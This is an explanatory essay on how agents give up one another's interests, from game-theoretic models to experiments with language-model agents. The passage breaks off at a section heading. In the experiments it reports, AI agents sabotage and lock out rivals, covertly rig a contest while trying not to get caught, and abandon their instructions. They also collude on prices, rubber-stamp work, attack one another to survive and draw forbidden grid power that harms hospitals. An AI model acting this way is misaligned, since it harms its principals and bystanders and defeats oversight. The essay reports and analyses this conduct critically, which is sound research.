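# Sacrifice among interacting agents: how giving up one another's interests leads to collective failure

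## What counts as sacrifice, and when it is a failure

In a group of agents that affect one another, a sacrifice is a choice that gives up an agent's interest, either the chooser's own or another's, to serve a different interest. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Economists, biologists and computer scientists have long studied such sacrifices, mostly under other names, because groups whose members give up one another's interests can end up worse off than they had to be. But some sacrifices keep a group alive. A usable definition therefore has to cover sacrifices with good and bad results, and judging a result bad requires a separate standard.

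Neither "sacrifice" nor "sacrifice pattern" has a settled technical definition. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, uses "targeted sacrifice" for a failure in which the poorest member of a group bears the loss. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses "collective sacrifice" for a vote on a law that may remove one of the voters. Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman (2021), in *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, used "sacrifice" for a single move in a two-player game. Some writers also apply the word to competitions in which everyone gives up the same valued thing, but others dispute that usage. Writers on sacrifice thus use one term for different things, and they also use different terms for the same thing. Biologists have had similar trouble with "altruism" and "cooperation", and West,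 Griffin and Gardner warned in *Social semantics* that such inconsistency hinders communication between scientists.

### Payoffs, equilibria and principals

A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one agent. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) defines a game as a list of players, the options open to each, and a payoff for every player under every combination of choices. Total welfare is the sum of the players' payoffs. Welfare here means only how far the agents reach their goals, so a program can have a high payoff without feeling anything. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that they do not mean wellbeing by the term.

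The best-known game of this kind is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, both get 10 if both cooperate and 5 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 15 and the cooperator gets nothing. Each agent gets more by defecting, whatever the other does (15 instead of 10, or 5 instead of 0), so two self-interested agents both defect. Their choices form a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Being an equilibrium does not make an outcome good, and this one is Pareto-worse than mutual cooperation, which means it is worse for at least one agent and better for none. The outcomes that are not Pareto-worse than any available alternative make up the Pareto frontier.

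Most experiments on AI agents use either reinforcement-learning agents or language-model agents. A reinforcement-learning agent tries out actions, receives a number in return (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes. The agent's payoff is its reward, which the designer chooses. A reward that depends on the group's result, either alone or together with the agent's own, is called a team reward. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write more of it. Developers turn it into an agent by having it read a description of a situation and reply with an action, such as a message, a vote or a computer command. Experimenters usually state the payoffs in the instructions, but the model may not pursue them.

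Finally, many agents act for a person or organisation, called the agent's principal, whose interests can differ from the agent's. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) gives the example of self-driving cars, where engineers can write the cars' rewards but not the rewards of the people who use them.

### Who decides, who pays, who gains

These three questions sort sacrifices into forms. In an **imposed sacrifice**, one agent makes the decision and gains from it, while another bears the loss. Chen's main example has three language-model agents with 1, 5 and 6 units of resources, which must together put 10 units into a common fund. After any round that falls short, the rule eliminates the poorest agent. The two richer agents could cover the whole amount with their combined 11 units. But if one gives generously while the other holds back, the generous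 agent may become the poorest. Holding back is therefore the safe move, and if both do it, the agent with 1 unit is eliminated after the first round. Chen classes this as stable play.

Changing one sentence of the rules so that the agents vote on whom to eliminate changes the form of sacrifice to **member removal**, in which a group decides that one of its members will bear the loss. That member may have had a vote. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the agent that a law would remove casts one of the five votes on that law.

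In **mutual sacrifice**, competitors each give up the same valued thing and end with the same relative standing as before, so the only losers are the competitors themselves. Suppose two shops share a town's customers equally, and both start opening on Sundays to win customers from each other. If they still split the same trade, both owners have lost their day off without gaining any customers.

In **self-sacrifice**, the agent that makes the decision bears the loss, and others gain. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* similarly defines altruism as a willingness to give up payoffs or fitness for another individual's benefit. Khan (2024), in *The Limits of Our Explanation*, describes an extreme case in the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*. When its cells gather into a spore-producing body, about six in ten die and provide nutrients that help others turn into hardy spores.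 Cells don't make decisions in the ordinary sense, so biologists classify behaviour purely by its effects.

Their scheme, which goes back to W. D. Hamilton, is the established classification closest to the four forms. It classifies a behaviour by its effects on the lifetime reproductive success of the actor and the recipient. In the plus-and-minus notation of *War and peace*, the combinations are mutual benefit (+/+), selfishness (+/−), altruism (−/+) and spite (−/−). Imposed sacrifice belongs under selfishness and self-sacrifice under altruism. Spite is a sacrifice only if the damage serves some further interest. Since the scheme has one actor and one recipient, it has no obvious place for a vote, or for a race in which everyone loses something.

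Effects alone also don't show who decided on a sacrifice, which can matter even when the losses are identical. *Pessimism of the Will, Optimism of the Intellect* (2024) studies contract-signing protocols, in which a party loses if it hands over its signature without receiving everyone else's. A dishonest party might accept that loss to help an accomplice, or it might have expected a share of the gains and been double-crossed. The paper calls the first case "losing by sacrifice" and the second "losing by being cheated". It also adds a message that a successful cheat can send to announce that another party's loss was not a sacrifice made on the cheat's behalf. In the terms used above, the willing accomplice makes a self-sacrifice, while the double-crossed party suffers an imposed sacrifice.

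### Trade, competition, accidents and punishment

In a fair trade, each side gives something up but values what it receives more, so neither loses overall. A deal made under threat differs because the side that refuses loses something it already had.

Ordinary competition is harder to distinguish from sacrifice. A runner who wins a race gains at the others' expense in the sense that they don't get the medal, but the medal was never theirs, and they lose nothing they already had. Sacrifice occurs when someone loses or gives up something other than the prize, as when one runner trips another, or when all of them ruin their health with the same drug and finish in the same order as before. This distinction depends on a baseline, a view of what each agent was entitled to keep, and people disagree about baselines. A shopkeeper who loses his living to a cheaper rival may well feel sacrificed, and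 game theory does not settle whether he is right.

In an accident, no agent chooses to give up another's interests. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, calls one kind "accidental steering" and gives a simple model in which several agents push on a shared system. Agent *i* contributes an amount α*ᵢ*, and every α*ᵢ* is smaller than a limit *a*, so no agent could do harm alone. But the sum of the contributions exceeds *a*, and beyond that point further pushing works against the agents' own goals. All of them may lose, but none has sacrificed another's interests. The same is true of an error that spreads from program to program, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists under "propagation and contagion". The accident becomes a sacrifice if the agents can see the damage and carry on because it falls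 on somebody else. Since it is often impossible to establish what a software agent intended, it is more practical to ask whether it had information about the loss and could have acted differently.

Punishment, unlike member removal, is a response to something the member did. The test is whether the member would avoid the loss by acting differently. Under Chen's rule for eliminating the poorest, it would not, because an agent that gives all it has to a fund that still falls short only becomes poorer. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since a group that wants to be rid of a member can often find an offence.

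### Four standards, and a game in which they disagree

A sacrifice leads to collective failure when the group ends with a worse outcome than another it could have reached. Whether an outcome is a failure therefore depends on what "worse" means. The outcome may be Pareto-worse than an alternative, have lower total welfare, miss the purpose the group was set up for, or leave one member with a share that those who judge it find unacceptable.

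The game from Ivanov, Egorov and Shpilman shows how much these can differ. It is the prisoner's dilemma described above, except that agent B has a third move, Sacrifice, which gives A 21 and B 0 regardless of A's move.

| Choices | A gets | B gets | Total | Pareto-worse than another outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both defect | 5 | 5 | 10 | Yes |
| Both cooperate | 10 | 10 | 20 | No |
| A defects, B cooperates | 15 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
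| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | 15 | 15 | No |
| B sacrifices | 21 | 0 | 21 | No |

B's sacrifice produces the most total welfare, 21 against 20 for mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation gives the worst-off member the most, and the sacrifice ties for last on that measure. Neither outcome is Pareto superior to the other, because moving from either one to the other makes someone worse off.

When B defects against a cooperating A, B takes everything and the pair ends up five points short of what mutual cooperation would have brought. This is plainly an imposed sacrifice, yet it is not Pareto-worse than any other outcome in the table, because every alternative would leave B worse off. The reverse outcome, in which A exploits B, is Pareto-worse only because B could have given A even more. Someone who judges outcomes only by Pareto comparisons therefore cannot object to exploitation, as long as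 the exploiter does well enough out of it.

The standard used to reward agents in training affects whether they sacrifice themselves. Ivanov and colleagues rewarded each agent with (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times the total, and raised λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Both agents learned to defect up to 0.3 and to cooperate from 0.4 to 0.8. At 0.9 and above, B sacrificed itself. Sacrificing gives B a reward of 21λ and mutual cooperation gives it 10 + 10λ, so sacrifice is rewarded more once λ passes 10/11, or about 0.91, which is close to where the agents switched. At λ = 1, B will give up everything it has to raise the total by even one point. Ivanov and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that would wait at a crossroads indefinitely as long as the average arrival time fell.

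In their 2023 paper, Ivanov and colleagues object to treating high total welfare as proof of cooperation. They argue that selfish agents can easily exploit agents that forgo their own goals for the common good, and that cooperation should also be an equilibrium. B's sacrifice is not an equilibrium, because B could do better by changing its move alone. Neither is mutual cooperation in a single round of this game, so they change the game by adding a mediator that acts for the agents that agree to it and defects against the rest. Requiring an equilibrium is sensible alongside a standard of welfare, but it would be useless by itself, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

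Whether a system has missed its purpose is a separate question. When Chen's agent with 1 unit is eliminated, the other two still hold 11 and can fill a fund of 10, so someone who cares only about the fund has lost nothing. If the target were 12, the same elimination would make it unreachable.

### Triage

A medic reaches five injured people. One needs two hours of treatment, and the other four would die in that time, though each needs only a few minutes. The medic treats the four. This is a sacrifice under the definition, since the medic gives up one person's interest for the others. The medic neither loses nor gains, so the case is best described as member removal, with one person deciding on the group's behalf. Similarly, a software operator may slow or stop one agent in an overloaded system to keep the rest running.

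The result is hard to call a failure, because no available alternative saves everyone, total welfare is as high as it can be, and the purpose was to save lives. It is still open whether the person left untreated got a fair share, and people tend to judge that by how the medic chose. The medic can defend choosing by how much time each patient needs, but not by personal dislike.

A sacrifice is triage only if it prevents a larger loss and no smaller sacrifice would. It is easy to claim that both conditions hold, but sometimes they don't. In Chen's example, one agent goes and two carry on, although 11 units were available against a target of 10 and nobody had to go. From outside, this might be mistaken for a hard choice.

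### When the agents gain and their principals lose

Suppose a company has one agent write software and another check it, and rewards both for every task they close. The checker learns to approve everything. Both agents' payoffs rise, and neither gives up anything of its own. If the group includes only the agents, there is no sacrifice and no failure, even though the company gets faulty software.

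The sensible reading is that the agents have jointly imposed a sacrifice on their principal, so a verdict of failure must state whose payoffs it counts. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) does this in its list of twenty ways agents can fail one another, defining each relative to the agent's own principal. Manheim had defined failure relative to the agent itself, as occurring when an agent that could have done well behaves in ways that hurt its own outcome because of what other agents do, and by that definition the obliging checker has not failed.

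Counting principals also changes how some generous behaviour looks. The car that waits forever at the crossroads sacrifices its passenger's time rather than any interest of its own. An agent that gives up its payoff for the group may likewise be giving away something that belongs to the person it works for. Unless that person agreed, this is closer to imposing a sacrifice on them than to self-sacrifice.

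### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of groups of AI agents much more broadly, by whether cooperation was wanted and how far the agents' objectives coincide. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite a shared objective. Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents whose objectives partly differ, so it includes overfishing as well as war. Collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wanted. Sacrifice can occur in all three categories, but none of them is defined by it.

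The idea of sacrifice fits miscoordination least well. If two agents have identical preferences, neither can gain at the other's expense. But Hammond and colleagues also include cases where shared interests only outweigh conflicting ones, and in those cases a sacrifice can be wasted. They tested two language models in simulated traffic, one trained on American driving conventions and the other on Indian ones. The American-trained model pulled over to the right for emergency vehicles and the other to the left. Although both gave way, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The test was small and designed to make the conventions clash, so it shows that the failure is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

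Imposed and mutual sacrifice fit best under conflict, for which the prisoner's dilemma is the standard model, but the fit is imperfect. Because conflict is defined using the Pareto frontier, it excludes the outcome in which B takes 15 and A gets nothing. Hammond and colleagues also exclude zero-sum games if cooperation was the aim, reasoning that these offer no joint gain to miss. The classification therefore omits much efficient exploitation, which can be identified only by a standard based on total welfare or individual shares.

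In collusion, the agents do well and people outside the group bear the loss. German petrol stations began to adopt self-adjusting pricing programs widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues cite, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations shared a market, and by 9 per cent across all markets with more than one station. The natural explanation is that the programs had learned not to undercut each other, although the evidence for this is the margins, not a record of any agreement. The higher margins were a success for the stations, which were the programs' principals, but came at drivers' expense.

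## Gaining at one another's expense

Imposed sacrifice is the easiest of the four forms to model because two numbers are enough. Suppose each of two agents can take something from the other. The taker gains g and the other agent loses h, which is larger than g because something is broken or wasted in the process. For example, a thief who tears the copper pipes out of a house may sell them for 200 euros and leave the owner with a repair bill of 500. In hundreds of euros, g is 2 and h is 5. An agent that neither takes nor loses anything has a payoff of 0. There are four possible outcomes (the first agent's payoff comes first).

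| | Second agent refrains | Second agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| First agent refrains | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| First agent takes | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If the other agent refrains, taking brings 2 instead of 0. If the other agent takes, taking brings −3 instead of −5. Taking is therefore the dominant choice, meaning that it leaves an agent better off, here by g, whatever the other does. So both agents take, and each ends at g − h, or −3, though both could have had 0. This happens because each agent ignores the loss it causes the other, which is larger than its own gain. Neither has made a mistake, and neither needs to wish the other harm.

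This taking game is a prisoner's dilemma for any positive g and any larger h. The lone taker does best (g), followed by agents that both refrain (0), agents that both take (g − h) and the lone victim (−h). Setting g = 5 and h = 10 and adding 10 to every payoff gives the earlier version, with payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0. Taking always gains an agent g, whatever the other agent does, whereas in some other prisoner's dilemmas defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. This makes it easier to see what the gain and the harm each contribute.

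Adding more agents doesn't change the result. Suppose n agents stand in a ring and each can take from the agent on its left. Taking still adds g whatever the others do, so every agent takes, gains g from the agent on its left, loses h to the agent on its right and ends at g − h. With the numbers above, ten agents lose 30 between them. A victim in a ring can't take from the agent that took from it, as it could in a pair, because it can only take from the agent on its left, which has done it no harm.

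The failure depends on the harm h being larger than the gain g. If an agent gained 5 by taking and the other agent lost 2, taking would still be dominant, but both would end at 3, which is more than either gets from mutual restraint. There is no collective failure, because each act of taking raises the total by 3. But if only one agent can take, it gains 5 and the other loses 2 with nothing in return, as when a profitable factory spoils the water of a single fisherman. Total welfare has risen and the outcome is not Pareto-worse than restraint, so any complaint has to be about the fisherman's share. The factory could compensate him and still come out ahead, but nothing in the game requires it to.

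### When repetition prevents taking

Most agents meet more than once, so a victim can retaliate. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes a strategy called grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. According to the paper, two agents that both follow this strategy are in equilibrium if both give the future enough weight. In the taking game, we can calculate how much weight is enough.

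Let δ be the weight that an agent gives to the next round compared with the present one. It may be below 1 because the agent is impatient, or because there may be no next round, in which case δ is the probability that there is one. An agent that always refrains gets 0 in every round. An agent that takes gets g now and g − h in every later round, since from then on both take. In total, taking is worth

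g + (g − h)(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = g − (h − g) · δ/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good if this is zero or less. Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives δ ≥ g/h, which is 0.4 with g = 2 and h = 5. At δ = 0.5, an agent that takes gains 2 at once and loses 3 later. At δ = 0.3, the later loss is only about 1.3, so taking is better.

Oddly, the threshold is lower when taking is more destructive, because retaliation is more destructive too. Deterrence is hardest when the taker gains almost everything the victim loses. With g = 4 and h = 5, for example, the agents need a δ of at least 0.8.

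Reaching the threshold makes restraint one equilibrium among many. Taking in every round is still an equilibrium at any δ, because an agent that expects the other to always take does best by taking too. Conitzer and Oesterheld consider this a serious weakness of using repetition as a remedy, because the agents still have to settle on the same equilibrium. Under grim trigger, a single misread message would also leave both agents at −3 permanently.

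Several ordinary circumstances make the threat of retaliation ineffective, including a last round that everybody knows about. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both agents defect in it. Since they will defect in the last round whatever happens, cooperating in the round before can't secure cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to the first. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) notes that announcing the end of its 15-round game would make constant defection the only prediction. The language models in that study were not told when the game would end, and they cooperated in 89 to 95 per cent of their valid choices through round 15. That is consistent with the theory, since an agent that expects the game to continue has reason to cooperate.

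Other results fit the theory less well. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) ran tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the chance of the game ending after each round rose from 10 to 25 and then to 75 per cent. Google's Gemini behaved much as the theory predicts. After an opponent exploited it, it returned to cooperating 3.4 per cent of the time when the chance of ending was 10 per cent and 1.7 per cent of the time when it was 25 per cent. At 75 per cent, it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as the expected length of the game fell, and at 75 per cent it always cooperated. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests of language models in several such dilemmas, found that the benefit of repetition hardly depended on the chance of another round, as earlier studies of the prisoner's dilemma had also found. A designer can therefore use the threshold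 g/h to work out when restraint is in an agent's interest, but it is a poor guide to what a language model will do.

Retaliation also requires the victim to notice the loss and know who caused it. If this happens with probability q for each act of taking, the same calculation gives a threshold of g/(g + q(h − g)), which equals g/h when q = 1. If the victim catches one act in ten, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.87. In *CoopEval*, reputation worked significantly less well than repetition, although records of past behaviour might be expected to solve the problem of anonymity. The models even cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history.

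Slow news has a similar effect. Suppose each agent in the ring sees only what happens to itself, and takes permanently once its neighbour has taken from it. The damage moves one agent further each round and reaches the original taker after n − 1 rounds, harming every other agent first. Restraint then requires δⁿ⁻¹ to be at least g/h. For ten agents, that means a δ of about 0.90. Conitzer and Oesterheld report experiments with networks in which news of a defection spreads between neighbours. As the conditions for cooperation gradually worsened, the largest group able to sustain it dropped abruptly from all the agents to none, and they conclude that repetition is a brittle solution.

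Scarcity drives agents to take from one another mostly by making future consequences matter less. An agent that will starve tonight unless it takes another's food has no reason to consider retaliation tomorrow. If losing the food kills the victim, there may also be nobody left to retaliate.

### Agents that almost agree

Agents in the taking game care only about themselves, but building agents that care about the common result may not fix the problem. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, the agents come close to caring about the common result, and it barely helps. Two agents each provide part of a service and choose a quality from 0 to 7. The quality of the whole service is the lower of the two numbers. Each agent's payoff is that quality plus a bonus of 4 if it chose the lower number, or 2 if both chose the same number.

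If both choose 7, each gets 9. An agent that drops to 6 lowers the service to 6 but collects the whole bonus, so it gets 10 and the other gets 6. It gains 1 while the other loses 3, as in the taking game but on a smaller scale. The other agent then does best by dropping to 5, which gives it 9. Each agent has a reason to go below the other until both are at 0, where the service is worthless and each gets 2. This is the only equilibrium. According to Conitzer and Oesterheld, typical learning programs that optimize only their own reward would end up there too.

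In Conitzer's *AI Agents May Cooperate Better If They Don't Resemble Us*, a set of lecture slides, the temptation is smaller still. Qualities run from 100 down to 0 in steps of ten, and the bonus is 22. Two agents at 100 get 111 each. The first to lower its quality gets 112 and leaves the other with 90. It gains less than 1 per cent and starts a decline that ends with both agents getting 11.

Economists call this game the traveller's dilemma. It shows that good intentions towards the group do not protect it if each member also has a slight private interest in doing less than the others. The example is less alarming if the agents meet again and can see each other's quality. Grim trigger then supports the top quality at any δ above 1/8 in the small version and above about 0.01 in the large one, because an agent gains little by doing less and loses much afterwards. The danger arises when agents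 meet only once, cannot inspect each other's work, or learn without considering the other's past actions.

### Three agents and one program

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, describes tests of what the company's Claude agents do when they get in one another's way. In the main experiment of this kind, three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program, the server side of a web service, from Python into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The experimenters watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

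All the models Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging them. They locked one another out, shut down one another's programs and disguised their own. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds: force, when one agent had shut the others out; passivity, when all but one refused to go on; a truce that every agent accepted; and episodes that did not end.

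Outcomes differed widely between models. With Mythos 5, the most capable model named in the results, 98 per cent of the episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or were still running when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models were over within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised to one another in notes, removed their hostile programs, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in.

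In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent won by force before any truce and later undid what it had done. Counting only how runs ended therefore understates how often one agent imposed a loss on another. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better coordinated and can take forceful action more quickly.

The program could end up in only one language, so at least two of the three assignments were bound to fail. This was a collective failure because the agents fought, which was avoidable and could leave the service unusable for everyone. One Mythos Preview agent recognised this danger while considering whether to lock the others out. It noted that a lockout might harm real colleagues, and weighed that harm against an endless struggle that would make the system useless. This is a triage argument, but it fails the test for triage because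 the agent could have made a smaller sacrifice by stopping to ask a person which language to use.

A truce between agents can also come at the expense of the instructions some of them were given. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to settle their dispute with a speed contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for fast programs, looked for measures that would favour it but seem neutral to the others, and reminded itself not to get caught doing so. It won, and the other two gave way gracefully, abandoning their instructions without asking the people who had issued them.

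### Copies that go wrong together

Copies of one model tend to act alike, which changes what happens when each tries to gain at the others' expense. Anthropic reports that agents that could talk during a repeated prisoner's dilemma all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, and their overall rewards fell sharply. The company gives no payoffs or scores, so the size of the loss is unknown.

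The result is awkward for the argument that similarity should help agents cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that an agent who knows its opponent is a copy of itself might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice, and that it should therefore cooperate, since mutual cooperation beats mutual defection. The standard reply is that one agent's choice does not cause the other's, so defecting is still better whatever the other does. Philosophers have disagreed about this for half a century. The experiment shows that similar agents can fail to use their similarity and all reach the same bad outcome.

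The agents' similarity did more visible damage in a test with a job queue. Agents had to get jobs through a system of limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that sent requests for a place thirty times a second. They made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, or roughly one for every 20,500 requests. Each extra request slightly improves the sender's chance of a place but adds to the load on everyone, so the situation resembles the taking game with many agents. These figures come from a single run, and Anthropic does not say how many jobs would have gone through if the agents had taken turns. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and on the model. Communication also carries risks, since agents running competing shops used a private channel to fix prices.

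Some of this may be poor coordination rather than readiness to harm others. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the two models that fought longest over the program, also did badly when the agents had a common goal. In groups of 80 building a computer game, they proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code respectively, but few became part of it, often because the changes clashed. Agents that cannot combine their work even with a shared goal are unlikely to find a compromise when their goals conflict.

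### Starvation experiments

In two simulations from 2025, language-model agents could survive at one another's expense. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, adapted Sugarscape, a simulation of creatures that gather food on a grid. Their agents spent energy whether they moved or stayed put, and died when it ran out. They could share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy. The instructions explained these rules but did not tell the agents to survive. In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. A second version added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

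| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked ("game" version) | Shared ("game" version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

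Masumori and Ikegami read this as evidence of genuine survival instincts, and say that larger models are more aggressive. Their table does not support the claim about size, because neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 ever attacked. The claim about survival instincts rests on little data. Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials for each entry. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials without the extra sentence and in one of six with it, and a gap that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

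The attacks also probably did not leave the pair worse off in total, so they are a poor example of collective failure, though they clearly involve imposed sacrifice. An agent with 20 units that stays put lives for about 20 turns. If it kills its neighbour at once, it gains roughly the 20 turns the neighbour would have had. Measured in turns of life, g is therefore about equal to h, and both agents were going to die anyway because that world had no food.

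*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) is the better example, because all the agents in its simulation could have survived. Four copies of a model must last 13 turns, which takes 12.5 units of power each. In the scarce setting, each starts with 10 units, and they share a battery that holds another 10. If each draws 2.5, all four survive. But an agent may draw up to 5 at a time, and anything beyond 2.5 doesn't help it survive and may cause another agent to die. Taking more than one needs therefore has a g near zero and an h as large as it can be.

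Average survival over ten runs was only 45 per cent for the Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, 40 per cent for the Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B agents and 50 per cent for the agents running the smaller Qwen 2.5 model. Their consumption figures imply that these groups emptied the battery. There was enough power, but they divided it badly. Agents could give one another power, but none in these three groups ever did. They could also talk, although the instructions warned against spending many turns on it.

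The models with high survival rates mostly achieved them by harming others. Agents could also draw 10 units at a time from a city grid, although the instructions said this was forbidden and harmed people by cutting power to hospitals and homes. Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did so 36 times per run in the scarce setting, and all of them survived. Scarcity was not the only reason, because these agents still drew on the grid about 25 times per run when they already had more than twice the power they needed.

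A third simulation, in *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether taking from others is beneficial in the long run. It placed eight agents running GPT-5-mini in a prehistoric society where they could gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have offspring. Two agents cared only about themselves, two about their kin, two about those who cared for others in return, and two about everyone. Offspring inherited these dispositions. The table shows the number of runs in which each type still had living members after 80 steps.

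| Setting | Runs | Everyone | Those who reciprocate | Kin | Self only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Little time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Dispositions hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Over all 20 runs, the selfish type lasted in 4 and the type that cared for everyone lasted in 12. When food was scarce, agents occasionally killed one another. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that these would never help them and were competing for the same food, and kin-minded agents attacked selfish ones first. Selfishness therefore hurt selfish agents partly because other selfish agents saw them as a threat. This does not happen in the plain taking game, where an agent's character does not affect how others treat it. With four to eight runs per setting, the differences between the other three types are too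 small to rank them with confidence.

All of these models are old by late 2026. The versions of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku date from autumn 2024, and those of Gemini 2.5, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 date from spring 2025. The models in the battery study are about as old or older, and GPT-5-mini is no longer recent. Their rates of attacking and sharing are weak evidence of how the systems people use now behave. In Anthropic's experiments, the newer models reached truces far more often than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which are newer than any model in the starvation studies.

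### Were the instructions to blame?

A sceptic can reply that the experimenters found conflict because they wrote it into the instructions. Three agents with incompatible orders must clash unless one disobeys. Mohammadi and Yavari describe their prompt as neutral, but they made survival each agent's primary goal and told agents to act decisively instead of negotiating at length. Masumori and Ikegami listed killing a neighbour for its energy among the available actions, and one harmless sentence about a game may have been enough to stop most of GPT-4o's attacks. Zhou and colleagues assigned selfishness by instruction and acknowledge that individual agents were following it. The only finding they claim is which type of agent survived.

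The sceptic is right about much of this. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) sets out a way to check whether results depend on the prompt's wording. It keeps a ten-round prisoner's dilemma and its payoffs fixed, and varies only how the prompt describes the agent's character, frames the game and presents its memory, with 30 simulations for each version. If cooperation changes between versions, the wording must be responsible. A study that uses only one prompt cannot rule out that its wording produced the result. In the battery study, adding a few lines about guilt and connection cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's use of the forbidden grid from 36 times per run to 8.5. No percentage in these experiments is a fixed property of a model, and claims of a survival instinct go well beyond the evidence.

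But models behaved differently under the same instructions, so the instructions cannot be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 received the same contradictory assignments, and one nearly always made peace while the other usually did not. In the same scenario with two starving agents and the same text, GPT-4o agents mostly attacked and Claude 3.5 Haiku agents mostly shared. Mohammadi and Yavari compared eleven models pair by pair within each setting and found a statistically significant difference in unethical behaviour in about 84 per cent of the comparisons. Most plausibly, the instructions created the opportunity to gain at another's expense, and the model influenced how often an agent took it.

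Contradictory instructions also arise outside the laboratory, contrary to what the objection assumes. Anthropic designed the migration test after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Agents that work for different people will sometimes receive incompatible orders without anybody intending it. An operator who writes all the instructions can check them for conflicts beforehand. But when agents from three companies share a system, there may be nobody who has all three sets of instructions to compare, and the outcome then depends on what the agents do once they discover the conflict.

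## Competition in which everyone gives up the same thing

Competitors can make one another worse off even when each gives up only something of its own, as the two shops do when both open on Sundays. The blogger Scott Alexander described many such cases in his 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*, and readers have since called the trap "Moloch". Alexander took the name from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, and it goes back to a biblical god associated with child sacrifice (Language Log, *"Moloch's bargain"?*). He also used the term "multipolar trap", for a situation in which several powers compete and nobody is in charge of them all.

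Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* counts fourteen scenarios in *Meditations on Moloch*, including arms races, cancer, and a crowded island where only the rats that do nothing but compete survive. The scenarios have less in common than *Meditations on Moloch* suggests, so the general argument behind them is easier to assess.

### The argument, premise by premise

1. Competitors depend for their survival on how well they do by one measure, such as sales.
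2. Each can do better by that measure if it gives up something else that it values, such as paying decent wages.
3. At least one competitor does so.
4. Competitors that do not follow lose ground, and eventually others replace them.
5. Any competitor can make the same trade, so once all the survivors have made it, none has an advantage.
6. No competitor can afford to restore the lost value alone, and they have no means of binding one another to restore it together.

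If all six premises hold, the survivors end up with the same relative standing as before, and the value is gone. Alexander then makes the bolder claim that the process repeats with one value after another until the competitors have nothing left to trade away. That requires the premises to hold again for each value, and the second often won't. For example, a firm that cuts wages until its best workers leave gains nothing from the sacrifice. The fifth can also fail, because if only one firm can make the trade, it keeps its lead and wins.

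### A contest with numbers

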